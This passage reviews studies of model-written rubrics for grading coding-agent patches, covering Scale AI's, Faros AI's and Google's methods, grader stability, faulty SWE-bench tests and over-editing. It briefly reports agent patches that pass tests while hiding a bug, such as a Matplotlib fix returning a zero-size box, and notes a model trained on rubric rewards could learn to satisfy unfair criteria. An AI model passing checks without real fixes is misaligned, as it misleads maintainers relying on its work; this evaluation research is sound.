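To test repeatability, the researchers drew 20 tasks at random for each of two rubric writers, Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, and took five criteria from each task. GPT-5 then graded each criterion five times on the same patch. The researchers counted a criterion as unstable if the five verdicts were not all the same. 2% of Sonnet 4.5's criteria were unstable, compared with 9% of Qwen3-32B's.

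That is 2 and 9 criteria out of 100. If the criteria are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about 0.2% to 7% and about 4% to 16%, so they overlap. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because criteria from the same task share a patch and a topic. The result is evidence that GPT-5 is fairly steady on criteria like these, but only weak evidence that better models write steadier criteria.

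Even 2% instability can matter when two patches have close scores. If there are 20 criteria and the instability is spread evenly among them, about a third of patches would have at least one verdict that might change on another grading. One changed verdict would typically move the score by about 0.05, enough to reverse a close choice.

Some criteria are also stable because they are nearly impossible to fail. One rubric requires that the patch "does not modify the constructor" of a certain class. Few patches would have any reason to modify it, so the grader will return the same verdict every time, and that verdict provides little information about the patch. The test also kept each rubric fixed, so it did not measure variation between rubrics.

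### Agreement with tests and with human patches

The scores separate passing patches from failing ones fairly well. On rubrics written by Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B's passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0, while its failing patches varied widely, often scoring around 0.4 to 0.5. The AUROC was 0.886, but it appears to pool patches from all tasks, which may overstate how well the grader performs.

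The reported area under the precision-recall curve is 0.722. This value is higher when fewer failing patches rank among the passing ones near the top. Random scores would give about 0.23, the share of Qwen3-32B's patches that passed.

Failing patches lost points on three of the four axes, for missed requirements, needless edits and likely runtime errors. They scored well on integrity, so most were honest attempts that didn't work. Passing patches came close to full marks on spec alignment and integrity. They lost points mainly on file change, for editing more than the task needed, and occasionally on runtime. If the file change scores are right, those criteria detect unnecessary edits that the tests miss.

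The human reference patches give some reason to doubt that. They pass every test by definition, yet averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, below the range where most of Qwen3-32B's passing patches scored. They averaged 0.87 on Opus 4.5's rubrics and 0.67 on Qwen3-32B's. The main category where they didn't score highly was file change, where the criteria could be stricter about where to make an edit than the project's own developers had been. Some of the lost points may be deserved, since METR's maintainers also turned down some merged human patches. But a rubric that rates agents' patches above the project's own fixes is probably over-specified in places.

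The scores also seem too generous. METR's maintainers rejected many test-passing patches from much stronger models, so they would probably reject many of Qwen3-32B's patches, even those scoring above 0.85.

### Failed criteria on patches that pass the tests

A test-passing patch can score low because it has a fault the tests missed or because the rubric is wrong. For a subset of 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues examined the failed criteria of test-passing patches that scored below 0.7 and judged 54% of those criteria useful. The largest categories of useful criteria, according to the blog post, concerned patches that missed the root cause of the bug (17.5%) and unhandled edge cases (15.1%). Other useful categories included unrelated changes and damage to the project's public functions.

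The other 46% included criteria that required one particular fix, covered the same fault as another criterion, or contradicted the issue or the reference patch. Some were based on different rules for tests than the benchmark's. One of the paper's examples requires the patch to add a new test, even though the paper's prompt for writing patches instructs the agent to leave tests alone.

GPT-5 did this sorting with access to the issue, the hidden tests and the reference patch. No human checked the results. GPT-5 had also given the original verdicts, at a lower reasoning setting, so it was in effect reviewing its own work. If it misreads a certain kind of code, it could wrongly fail a criterion and then uphold that verdict. The reference patch should have helped it catch some of these mistakes, but could also have led it to dismiss a fair complaint that applied to the reference patch too.

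The 54% is also a share of criteria, not patches. The blog post presents it as 54% of "disagreements" between rubrics and tests, and concludes that the rubrics are "often right" in such cases. That doesn't follow, because one badly flawed patch could account for a dozen useful failures while several good patches each fail a handful of unfair criteria.

Unfair criteria can also push a patch below the acceptance threshold. Suppose a rubric's weights add up to 40 and a patch misses criteria worth 14, for a score of 26/40, or 0.65. If 6 of those 14 points came from unfair criteria, removing those criteria would raise the score to 26/34, or 0.76, and the patch would be accepted.

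Where rubrics and tests agreed, GPT-5 judged 78% of the verdicts useful. Verdicts seem less reliable the more useful they would be as a supplement to the tests.

### The missing renderer in Matplotlib

One rubric, for a Matplotlib bug, shows both kinds of failure. Matplotlib can draw an inset, a small plot inside a larger one, and can save a figure with a "tight" option that trims the empty margins. To trim them, it has to work out where everything in the figure sits. Combining the two features crashed the program. The code that positions the inset needed a renderer, the object that does the drawing. It hadn't been given one, so it tried to get one from its figure, but its link to the figure was empty.

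Qwen3-32B's patch for the task matplotlib-26291 returns a box of zero width and height whenever the renderer is missing or the size calculation fails with either of two kinds of error. This stops the crash, and the patch passes because Matplotlib's test for this bug only saves a figure and doesn't check the image. But the trimming step now treats the inset as if it took up no space, and Raghavendra and colleagues point out that the user no longer gets a correctly placed inset.

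Sonnet 4.5's rubric for the task has 22 criteria, and several cover this problem. One requires that the inset keep its correct position and size. Others require that the fix work for both absolute and relative sizes, and when the user saves with the tight option. A maintainer would surely want to know that the patch had hidden the bug without fixing it, which the tests did not show.

Three other criteria in the rubric assume one particular fix. Two require the patch to fill in the empty link, `self.figure`, before the size calculation, and a third requires the link to be in place by the time the calculation uses it. Matplotlib's *inset_locator.py*, as of release 3.10.7, does neither. It gets a renderer from the figure that contains the inset and passes it to the calculation, which then doesn't need the link. The fix that the project originally merged may have looked different, but this one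 is valid, and the rubric would penalise it three times for a single choice. With equal weights, a patch that failed those three criteria and met the other 19 would score 0.86. The prompt's rule against scoring the same thing twice evidently didn't prevent this overlap.

The rubric for storing figures with aligned labels contradicts itself. One criterion requires a change to `figure.py`, while another also accepts a fix in a helper class in a different file. A patch that changes only the helper class meets the second criterion but fails the first.

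The rubric's catch in the paper's third example, from the web framework Django, is more convincing. Django's `ordered` property indicates whether a query's results are sorted, and it was wrong for some grouped queries. The patch passed the tests, but it clears the query's sort order every time a user adds a calculated column, which can also discard an order the user explicitly asked for. One criterion in the rubric requires a query with an explicit order to still count as ordered, even when it groups its results.

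### What a choice scored by tests can establish

Best@16 measures how well a rubric predicts test results, but not how well it chooses among patches that all pass. In the booking example, patches A and B both pass, so a grader that always preferred the messy patch B would have the same Best@16 as one that always preferred patch A. The rubrics' 54.2% therefore doesn't show whether they favor cleaner patches over messy ones that also pass.

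Quality criteria can still affect the result indirectly. An agent that misunderstands a bug often edits the wrong files, so a criterion about scope may help to predict failure. It can also lead to the wrong choice if a tidy patch that doesn't work scores higher than a messy one that does. Repeating the selection with one criterion removed at a time would show which ones help to predict test results, but a maintainer might still care most about a criterion that doesn't help.

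The known faults of SWE-bench Verified affect this experiment too. Sonnet 4.5 may have recalled some of the fixes that the researchers hid from it. The inset example suggests that it didn't always do so, because its rubric required a different fix from the one in Matplotlib's current code.

A direct test of quality would show maintainers pairs of patches that both pass, one with a high rubric score and one with a low score, and ask which they would rather merge. Raghavendra and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, did not run this test. They also left using rubric scores as a training reward to future work. A model trained that way could learn to satisfy the unfair criteria along with the fair ones.

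## The same rubrics used to measure coding agents

Someone choosing among 16 patches for one bug only needs to know which scores highest, but a company deciding which coding agent to pay for needs scores it can compare across many tasks. In November 2026, Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI adapted Scale AI's rubrics for that purpose and checked the scores against test results for 7,291 patches. Working patches usually scored higher than failing patches for the same task. But individual scores shifted a good deal when the agent wrote a new rubric, and the study didn't compare its rankings with human ones.

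Faros has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Time Machine, which replays a company's past engineering work with different models and agents to find out which do best. According to Faros' July 2026 blog post *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, the product relies on this kind of score. However, Gerek and colleagues published their rubrics, verdicts and prompts, so outsiders can recompute the main figures.

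### Changes to the method

The procedure mostly follows Scale AI's and uses the same four axes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the rubrics, and GPT-5.4 grades the patches with its reasoning switched off. The grader isn't given the rubric weights, so they can't affect its grades.

The biggest change is a prompt instruction for the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution can meet. Criteria must not require a particular function name, location or expression unless the issue calls for it. A criterion like "Adds a visit_Compare method", from Scale AI's rubrics, would break this rule. Criteria about added tests or documentation get the lowest weight, because a patch can fix the problem without them.

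The size of the human fix sets the length of the rubric:

$$N = \min\left(60,\ \mathrm{round}\left(8 + \frac{L}{12}\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of lines that the reference patch adds or removes, and $N$ is the number of criteria the agent should aim for. If the reference patch changes 33 lines, 8 + 33/12 is 10.75, so the agent aims for 11 criteria. The median reference patch in SWE-bench Verified changes 7 lines, which gives 9 criteria. The largest changes 232 lines, which is too few to reach the cap of 60 criteria.

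The rubrics had a median of 10 criteria, about half as many as Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Scale AI. The shorter length doesn't seem to have hurt them much. On 44 tasks from Sphinx, Gerek and colleagues compared three rules for setting the length, which produced rubrics averaging between 10.4 and 22.8 criteria. All three sets separated passing patches from failing ones about equally well, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75. The longer rubrics didn't show the advantage in making finer distinctions that Raghavendra and colleagues had argued for, at least on small fixes in one project.

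### Tuning the prompt against test results

The researchers produced the final prompt by revising a handwritten version with GEPA, a program that has a language model study a prompt's failures and propose changes. They tuned it on 809 patches with known test results, covering 185 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

Each candidate prompt earned points based on how its rubrics scored patches. If a patch passed the tests, the prompt earned points equal to the patch's rubric score. If the patch failed, the prompt earned one point for any score below 1.0 and none for a score of 1.0. The best of 16 prompts averaged 0.897 points per patch on the validation tasks, compared with 0.838 for the handwritten prompt.

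This is a strange target for a measure of partial progress. A failing patch that scores 0.95 earns the same full point as one that scores 0.10, so the tuning did not reward ranking a near miss above a poor attempt. It also treated every test result as correct, including those from faulty tests.

The tuning at least did not inflate the main results. It used 85 of the 500 tasks in the later evaluation, and the rubrics separated passing from failing patches less well on those 85 (mean AUROC 0.760) than on the other 415 (mean AUROC 0.838).

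### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

Gerek and colleagues treat a rubric as a sample from a longer, unwritten list of everything a maintainer who knew the project would require. A score can therefore be wrong because the agent left a real requirement out of the rubric or added a false one, or because the grader misjudged a valid criterion.

Better grading can't make up for bad criteria. In the booking example, Patch B copied a function instead of reusing it and scored 0.7. Without the criterion on reuse, it would have scored 7/8, or 0.875, however carefully the grader read the code.

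Both errors are hard to measure directly because nobody has the full list of requirements or a set of verdicts known to be correct. The researchers instead measured how much the scores changed when they repeated each step.

With the rubrics fixed, GPT-5.4 graded 400 patches five times each. The patches were the reference patch and a low-, middle- and high-scoring agent patch from each of 100 tasks. The standard deviation of a patch's score averaged 0.020, and 275 patches got exactly the same score every time. Scores in the middle of the range were less stable than high ones.

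More reasoning made the grader less consistent. At the medium reasoning setting, the standard deviation rose to 0.030 and the grader produced about ten times as much text. The average score changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches, so scores from the two settings aren't interchangeable, and nobody checked which setting was more accurate.

The researchers then had the agent write three separate rubrics for each of the same 100 tasks. The standard deviation between rubrics was 0.081, about four times the variation from regrading. With a fixed rubric, all five gradings put the four patches in the same order on 63 of the 100 tasks. Any two of the new rubrics produced the same order on only 33 to 37 tasks, even with scores averaged over five gradings per rubric.

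The averages over many tasks were much steadier. On the 77 tasks where some patches passed and others failed, the three sets of rubrics had mean AUROCs of 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818. So a comparison of two agents over a hundred tasks may well come out the same with different rubrics, but a comparison of two patches for one task often won't. For a single task, one could average the scores from several rubrics. Using three would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.05 if they vary independently, at a median cost of $0.25 each.

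*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of generated rubrics as training rewards, found similar instability. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 difficult environments, and in 27 of them the outcome depended on which rubric the researchers used. Having another model write the rubrics could add variation. Chen and colleagues cite GER-Eval, a 2026 study in which rubrics from one model were consistent with each other but differed considerably from those of other models. Faros used only Sonnet 4.6, so 0.081 probably understates how much scores would change if a different model wrote the rubrics.

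### Human patches and traces of the reference solution

The 500 human reference patches averaged 0.814. Only 59 of them met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. As in Scale AI's study, the reference patches scored lowest on file change (0.750) and highest on integrity (0.883).

That average is almost the same as the 0.82 that the reference patches scored on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics in Scale AI's study. If those patches lost points mainly because the old rubrics were over-specified, the new instruction should have raised the average noticeably. The two studies used different models, and some reference patches may deserve their low scores, but there is no sign here that the instruction solved the problem.

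Comparing passing patches gives more direct evidence of over-specification. Gerek and colleagues replaced variable names and constants with placeholders, then measured how much of the reference patch's code also appeared in each agent's patch. Passing patches that resembled the reference scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.78 for those written differently. The difference was largest on file change. Some criteria evidently describe the original developer's approach.

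Sonnet 4.6 may have worked out that route from the repository, or it may have remembered the real fix, since every task was public before its training. It isn't possible to tell which from the study. Even so, the rubrics measure more than similarity to the reference, because the AUROC was still 0.763 when the researchers compared only the differently written passing patches with the failing ones.

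### Agreement with test results

The patches came from 15 systems on the public leaderboard, submitted between June 2024 and December 2025. The weakest resolved 25% of the tasks it attempted and the strongest, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, resolved 79%. The mean per-task AUROC was 0.826, with a 95% interval from 0.805 to 0.847, over the 400 tasks (5,834 patches) that had both passing and failing patches.

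The rubrics' performance varied a lot from task to task. They ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 109 of the 400 tasks, but did no better than chance on 35. The mean was 0.868 for Django and 0.578 for the web library Requests, though Requests had only eight tasks.

The file change, spec alignment and runtime axes each had an AUROC of about 0.77 on their own. Integrity had only 0.583, which fits Scale AI's finding that failing patches also score well on it. A maintainer would still want to know about a weakened test, but the benchmark's test results are little help in checking whether the integrity verdicts are right.

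The 0.826 isn't comparable to the 0.886 that Raghavendra and colleagues reported, because the 0.886 pools Qwen3-32B's patches from all tasks. Suppose an easy task has nine passing patches and one failing patch, all scoring 0.9, and a hard task has one passing patch and nine failing ones, all scoring 0.4. Within each task, the scores don't separate passing patches from failing ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. But if we pool the 20 patches, most passing ones have high scores and most failing ones have low scores, so the AUROC is 0.90. The studies also used different patches, rubric writers and graders, so even two pooled figures wouldn't show which method is better.

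### Ranking agents by their failures

Tests treat every failing patch alike, whether it nearly works or does nothing useful. To test whether rubrics can distinguish these patches, Gerek and colleagues ranked the 15 systems by the average rubric score of their failing patches. The order nearly matched the ranking by share of tasks resolved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968, where 1 means identical order. This corresponds to a typical system being about one place off. An earlier check by Faros with six models on SWE-bench Pro gave 0.94, the value that swapping two neighbouring models would produce.

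Stronger and weaker systems fail on different tasks, which could distort the comparison. But the correlation was still 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed.

One explanation is that better agents get closer to a solution even when they fail. The test records partly support this. Among the weakest system's failing patches, 3.8% passed at least one of the tests that a fix was supposed to make pass, compared with 29.8% for the strongest system. However, 2,999 of the 3,606 failing patches passed none of those tests, and the correlation was just as high among them. For those patches, the test results don't show whether a higher score reflects more progress. Stronger models may also write more convincing code, which a grader that reads the code without running it could mistake for progress.

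The weakest system's passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than its failing ones, but the difference was only 0.062 for the strongest system, so the rubric scores barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Some of those failures may be valid patches that faulty tests rejected, since tasks that a strong agent fails are more likely to be flawed. But agents have improved since the end of 2025, and the scores could be even less informative for comparing current ones.

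The 15 systems also varied widely, resolving from 25% to 79% of tasks. A high correlation across that range doesn't show that the rubrics can distinguish between two agents only a few points apart, which is the choice companies often face.

### When the tests are wrong

Some disagreements between rubrics and tests come from flawed tests. In the task django-16667, Django's date picker crashed if a user entered an extremely large year. Thirteen of the 15 systems handled this by returning the numbers as entered, which is how the existing code handles other invalid dates. The reference patch returns "0-0-0", and the test requires exactly that text, which does not appear in the issue. All 15 systems failed the task. Of the 13 patches that returned the numbers as entered, nine scored 1.0 on the rubric, and the other four, which also edited other files, scored 0.909.

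The rubric was also narrow, but in the opposite direction. Two of its criteria required the existing way of handling invalid dates, so the reference patch lost 5 of the 22 points and scored 0.773.

Tests that are too narrow are common among the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the engineers found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests that enforced unstated details of the code. One is pylint-4551, where the task is to make Python's type hints appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a patch that uses any other name fails before the tests can check its behaviour. Gerek and colleagues cite this example but don't report a rubric score for it.

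Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. The human patch behind sympy-18199 fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives the text of only one. With other faults included, the total came to 59.4%. OpenAI chose hard tasks, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty.

SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks are broken falls between the two results, and the company withdrew its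 recommendation of the benchmark.

The engineers complained more often than the agents that tests checked too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

For example, django-14122 in SWE-bench Verified concerns the default order that a Django developer can set for a table's records. The task was to stop fields in this default order from affecting how a query groups its results. One patch also removed the effect of an order that the user had explicitly requested, but it passed because the tests only covered the default order.

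The rubric had a criterion for this regression, and the grader correctly marked it as unmet. But most of the gap between the patch's score of 0.083 and the reference patch's 0.958 came from other criteria. Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that two criteria described the reference patch's own mechanism, and that the grader could reasonably have passed the patch on three others. Dropping the first two and granting the other three would raise the score to 9/18, or 0.50, so the original score made the patch look far worse than it was.

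Faulty tests make correct verdicts look wrong, but they can also inflate a rubric's AUROC if the rubric has picked up the same arbitrary details as the tests. Tuning the prompt against test results may have encouraged this.

### When the grader is wrong

The clearest mistake is on astropy-8707, a task about reading astronomy files. One patch made the requested changes but left a stray fragment, `**kwargs):`, in another method. Python can't load a file with this error, so no tests ran. The patch still scored 0.943. None of the criteria covered whether the files were valid Python, and GPT-5.4 passed the patch on every runtime criterion.

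An ordinary syntax checker would catch this fault without a working copy of the project's environment. A grader could run the checker before reading the patch and give any file with invalid syntax a zero, much as FrontierCode does when a patch fails a blocker. Faros's method doesn't include such a step.

The grader can also give the same change different scores. For django-10914, the correct fix changes one setting, the default permissions for uploaded files. Twelve systems made effectively that change, and four of them changed nothing else. Three of those four patches scored 0.762, and the fourth scored 0.238.

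The whole difference came from four criteria, with a combined weight of 11 out of 21, that all depend on this one line. The grader passed three of the patches on all four criteria and failed the other on all four. Of all twelve patches, it passed five on these criteria and failed seven. One criterion requires uploaded files to end up with the new permissions under both of Django's ways of storing them. The patch contains only the setting, so the grader has to infer how the rest of Django uses it without seeing that code.

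Most patches get nearly the same score each time, so the average standard deviation of 0.020 obscures the risk of a large error. When several criteria depend on one point, a single misunderstanding by the grader can move the score by half the scale. Splitting a requirement into small criteria doesn't help much if the grader gets them all wrong together.

Gerek and colleagues don't estimate how often each kind of disagreement occurs, but Faros's blog post gives rough figures for an earlier version of the grader on about 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The figures cover 152 patches that failed the tests but that the grader scored higher than the average passing patch. A language model sorted these patches into categories that Faros had developed by reading a dozen cases.

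| Category | Share of the 152 patches |
|---|---|
| Nearly correct, but failed on something incidental | 47% |
| Valid solution with a different design from the official fix | 23% |
| Broken imports, junk files and similar faults | 12% |
| Incomplete work or placeholder code | 9% |
| Requested change works, but older tests fail | 7% |
| Faulty rubric | 1% |

Faros counts the broken and incomplete patches, about a fifth of the total, as the score's errors, and roughly three-quarters as cases where the score worked properly. The second figure is generous, because Faros's example of an incidental failure is a broken import, which is also one of the faults in the third row. This makes near misses hard to separate from grading mistakes. Faros also tried using disagreements between scores and tests to find broken benchmark tasks, but reports that this didn't work because the two also disagree on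 tasks that aren't broken.

### What the study leaves untested

Gerek and colleagues claim only that the scores rank patches roughly correctly, as judged by tests. A pass-or-fail result can't show whether a patch that scores 0.8 meets 80% of the requirements, or whether the step from 0.6 to 0.7 is as large as the step from 0.7 to 0.8. They also say they haven't established whether the results hold for languages other than Python, other benchmarks, or another pair of models. Most of the tasks are small, and 86% of the reference patches change a single file. Criteria about particular files might do more harm on a large new feature, where several designs could work.

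Outside the case studies, no human checked the criteria or verdicts. The study also didn't compare the scores with human rankings or test whether revisions by engineers would improve the rubrics. The researchers suggest asking people to rank several patches for the same task by how close each is to a finished solution. This would test whether the scores put failing patches in the right order, which matters most for comparing agents. But it wouldn't reveal requirements missing from the rubric, so experts would also have to list the task's requirements before seeing the rubric.

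## Rubrics drafted by a model and revised by engineers

Unlike Scale AI and Faros, Google had engineers correct the rubrics before using them. Its human-in-the-loop study, which Sherry Shi and colleagues published in November 2025, covered fixes for memory and concurrency errors. With the revised rubrics, a model grader wrongly rejected 3 of 44 valid patches, down from 15 with the unrevised drafts. But it still accepted almost a third of the invalid patches, no fewer than before. The engineers who decided which patches were valid also used the revised rubrics, so the results measure how faithfully the grader applied the rubrics more than whether the rubrics were right.

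### Agreement with and without a shared rubric

The bugs were found by sanitizers, tools that monitor a running program and report errors in how it uses memory or coordinates its threads. A common example is a data race, where two threads use the same data at once and at least one changes it. Each report comes with a failing test, but a patch can make that test pass by silencing the sanitizer, so someone has to read the patch to find out whether it fixes the bug.

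The researchers began with a pilot to see how well people agree on whether a patch is valid. Three engineers judged 52 patches for five bugs, all of which passed the test from the bug report. For each bug, each engineer read the report and the reference patch and wrote their own rubric. Their verdicts had a Fleiss's kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of only 0.31. The engineers disagreed about what had caused the bugs, about non-functional requirements and about whether a valid patch may include unnecessary changes. Some disagreements arose because an engineer had misunderstood the code.

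Each engineer also judged the same patches with a colleague's rubric, and agreement improved for every pair.

| Pair of engineers | Kappa when each used their own rubric | Kappa when both used the same rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

When the same engineer graded under two different rubrics, the two sets of verdicts had a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. Agreement between two engineers using the same rubric was always higher.

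The three engineers then discussed their disagreements, settled on a template, and wrote a shared rubric for each bug. Three new raters graded the same patches with these rubrics and reached a kappa of 0.66. This comparison is less controlled because both the raters and the rubrics had changed. With only five bugs, one unusually clear rubric could also account for much of the improvement.

Engineers can agree without a rubric if they answer the same precise question. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers whether machine-written patches were semantically equivalent to the human fix, meaning that they behave the same way. Five developers judged each of the 189 patches, and the average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.69. However, this standard excludes valid fixes that behave differently from the human fix,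 such as the Django date-picker patches that returned an invalid date as entered. Google had used the same standard in an earlier study of its repair agent, *Evaluating Agent based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which found an equivalent patch for 42% of machine-reported bugs and described its results as a lower bound. A rubric could in principle accept the valid fixes that this standard excludes.

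### How Google produced the rubrics

For the main experiment, the repair agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 sanitizer bugs. Two bugs had no patch that passed the test. The researchers randomly picked up to three different passing patches for each of the other 48, which gave them 115 patches. Most of the bugs were in C++ code.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from its description and the reference patch. One engineer edited the draft and recorded the reason for each edit, and a second engineer checked the edits. The engineers were six of the paper's authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the bug description and the revised rubric to judge each patch valid or invalid, and gave a justification. The rubrics have no weights, and a valid patch has to meet every requirement. Patch C in the booking example, which was tidy but didn't stop the crash, would be invalid.

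The template has sections for the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. The paper's example is a C++ class in which a new variable has no starting value, so the program reads whatever is in memory, and the rubric for it has four requirements.

| Requirement | What the patch has to do |
|---|---|
| Initialize the member | Give the variable a starting value |
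| Correct default value | Use the particular value that means "unset" |
| Robust implementation | Set the value in the line that declares the variable (an in-class initializer) |
| Correct location | Make the change in the file that defines the class, not in the test |

The third requirement is over-specified, because a programmer can also set the value in the class's constructors, the functions that run when the program creates an object of that class. A patch that did this in every constructor would fix the bug but fail the rubric. A reviewer might reasonably ask for an in-class initializer, since it also covers any constructor that somebody later adds without setting the value. But this rubric has no verdict between valid and invalid for a fix that works and could be better.

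### What the engineers changed

The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit came to 14% of the draft's length and the largest to 70%. The engineers deleted text from 39 rubrics, reworded 14 and added text to only 3. The paper groups the edits by purpose, and some rubrics needed more than one kind of edit.

| Problem in the draft | Rubrics |
|---|---|
| Superfluous demands | 31 |
| Over-specification based on the reference patch | 10 |
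| Factual errors, such as a wrong cause for the bug | 9 |
| Unclear scope, such as which files a fix may change | 6 |
| Inconsistent format or wording | 5 |

The superfluous requirements included extra tests, comments and dependencies, and general rules such as "changes must be minimal". The nine rubrics with factual errors are more worrying, because Gemini wrote them with access to the correct fix. Faros rarely attributed disagreements with the tests to the rubric, but Google's result is a reason to have people check rubrics line by line.

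Shi and colleagues conclude from the small number of additions that the drafts were too wordy rather than incomplete. That may be right, but it is easier to delete an excessive demand than to notice a missing requirement, especially when starting from someone else's list.

Work on other kinds of task suggests that models do miss requirements. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers without seeing the answers. About a quarter of the pairs were on coding. Model graders picked the answer that people preferred 27 percentage points more often with these rubrics than with model-written ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to unstated requirements that people inferred and models didn't. Google's drafts may have had fewer gaps, since Gemini could see the reference patch.

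### Agreement with the engineers' verdicts

Three engineers judged each of the 115 patches with the revised rubric and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They found 44 patches valid and 71 invalid. The researchers then compared this consensus with the verdicts the grader gave when it had the revised rubric, the draft rubric, a free-form rubric that Gemini wrote without the template, or only the reference patch.

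Precision is the share of accepted patches that are valid, and recall is the share of valid patches that the grader accepts. With the revised rubrics, the grader accepted 63 patches, including 41 of the 44 valid ones, so its precision was 0.65 (41/63) and its recall was 0.93 (41/44). The error counts in the table are calculated from the reported rates.

| What the grader had | Kappa | Precision | Recall | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) |
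|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 3 | 22 |
| Draft rubric | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 15 | 19 |
| Free-form rubric | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 8 | about 35 |
| Reference patch only | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 7 | 29 |

The revisions helped the grader judge valid patches. The draft rubrics had led it to reject good fixes that differed from the reference patch, and the engineers removed many of the requirements that caused those rejections.

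With the revised rubrics, the grader accepted 12 more valid patches and three more invalid ones. The additional valid patches raised precision from 0.60 to 0.65, and the paper also credits the revisions with keeping the grader from accepting invalid patches because of that rise. The increase of three invalid patches could be chance, but there is no sign that the revised rubrics made the grader better at catching bad fixes. That isn't surprising, since the engineers mostly deleted requirements.

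The grader did no better overall with the unrevised drafts than with the reference patch alone. The drafts made it stricter, so it accepted fewer bad patches but rejected more good ones. It did worst with free-form rubrics, when about 62% of its verdicts were correct, the same share it would have got right by rejecting every patch.

The paper gives no error bars. Even if we treat the patches as independent, the kappa of 0.57 has a margin of roughly 0.15 either way, so the size of the improvement over 0.38 is uncertain. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also an old model by now. Ten of its 25 errors with the revised rubrics came from overlooking a requirement, which a newer grader might do less often. Another six came from ambiguous rubrics, which a better grader can't do much about.

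The paper also reports a kappa of 0.75, but only for the 81 patches on which all three engineers agreed before any discussion. The reported figures imply that the grader matched the final verdict on only 19 of the other 34. It accepted 14 of the 25 patches that the engineers eventually found invalid, and rejecting all 34 would have matched the final verdict 25 times. Someone grading new patches won't know which ones engineers would disagree about, so 0.57 is the better guide to the grader's performance.

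The grader's rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. Of the 52 patches it rejected, 49 were invalid, but so were about a third of those it accepted. Shi and colleagues suggest using it as a filter, so that engineers only have to read the patches it accepts.

They applied the grader to all 504 patches that had passed the test from the bug report, and it rejected 219, or 43%. That probably understates the number of bad patches, because in the sample of 115, the grader rejected 45% and the engineers rejected 62%. Some of the 219 rejections were also wrong. The grader reported compilation errors in five patches that must have compiled for the test to run. One rubric required updates to a header file (which declares code for use in other files) and its dependencies, but the patches didn't use that header. Two engineers had approved the rubrics without catching this unnecessary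 requirement.

### The dispute over unnecessary changes

Nine of the grader's 25 errors concerned changes that went beyond the bug. The grader wrongly rejected only three patches in total, so at least six of these nine were patches that it accepted and the engineers rejected. Yet the engineers had deleted "changes must be minimal" from draft rubrics as superfluous. The paper doesn't report whether those patches were graded with rubrics that had lost this line. The engineers also at first disagreed with each other on 34 patches, nine of them because of unnecessary changes.

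Shi and colleagues propose a "Rule of Minimalism", under which any patch with unnecessary changes would be invalid. In some cases the rule would be easy to apply. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in working code, so they knew the smallest possible fix. One bug needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines of input checks and data conversions that none of the tests required.

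Because real bugs don't come with a known smallest fix, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) looked for unnecessary changes by removing one block of a patch at a time and rerunning the tests. The study covered 7,660 test-passing patches from 18 models, most of them on SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. However, 61% of the extra edits were to tests, 13% to documentation and only 21% to code.

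A strict minimalism rule could therefore reject patches for including tests and documentation, which METR's earlier study treated as necessary for a merge. The added tests caught 68% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the patched code, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

Human patches would fail such a rule too, because the tests still passed without about a third of the blocks of code in the developers' own patches. By this measure, the agents' code was 2.3 percentage points more necessary than the developers'. Goel and colleagues then used a stronger check, which also counted a block as necessary if it brought the program's behaviour closer to that of the developer's version. The agents' code scored 4.5 points worse than the developers' on this check, so whether agents make more unnecessary changes than people depends on what counts as necessary.

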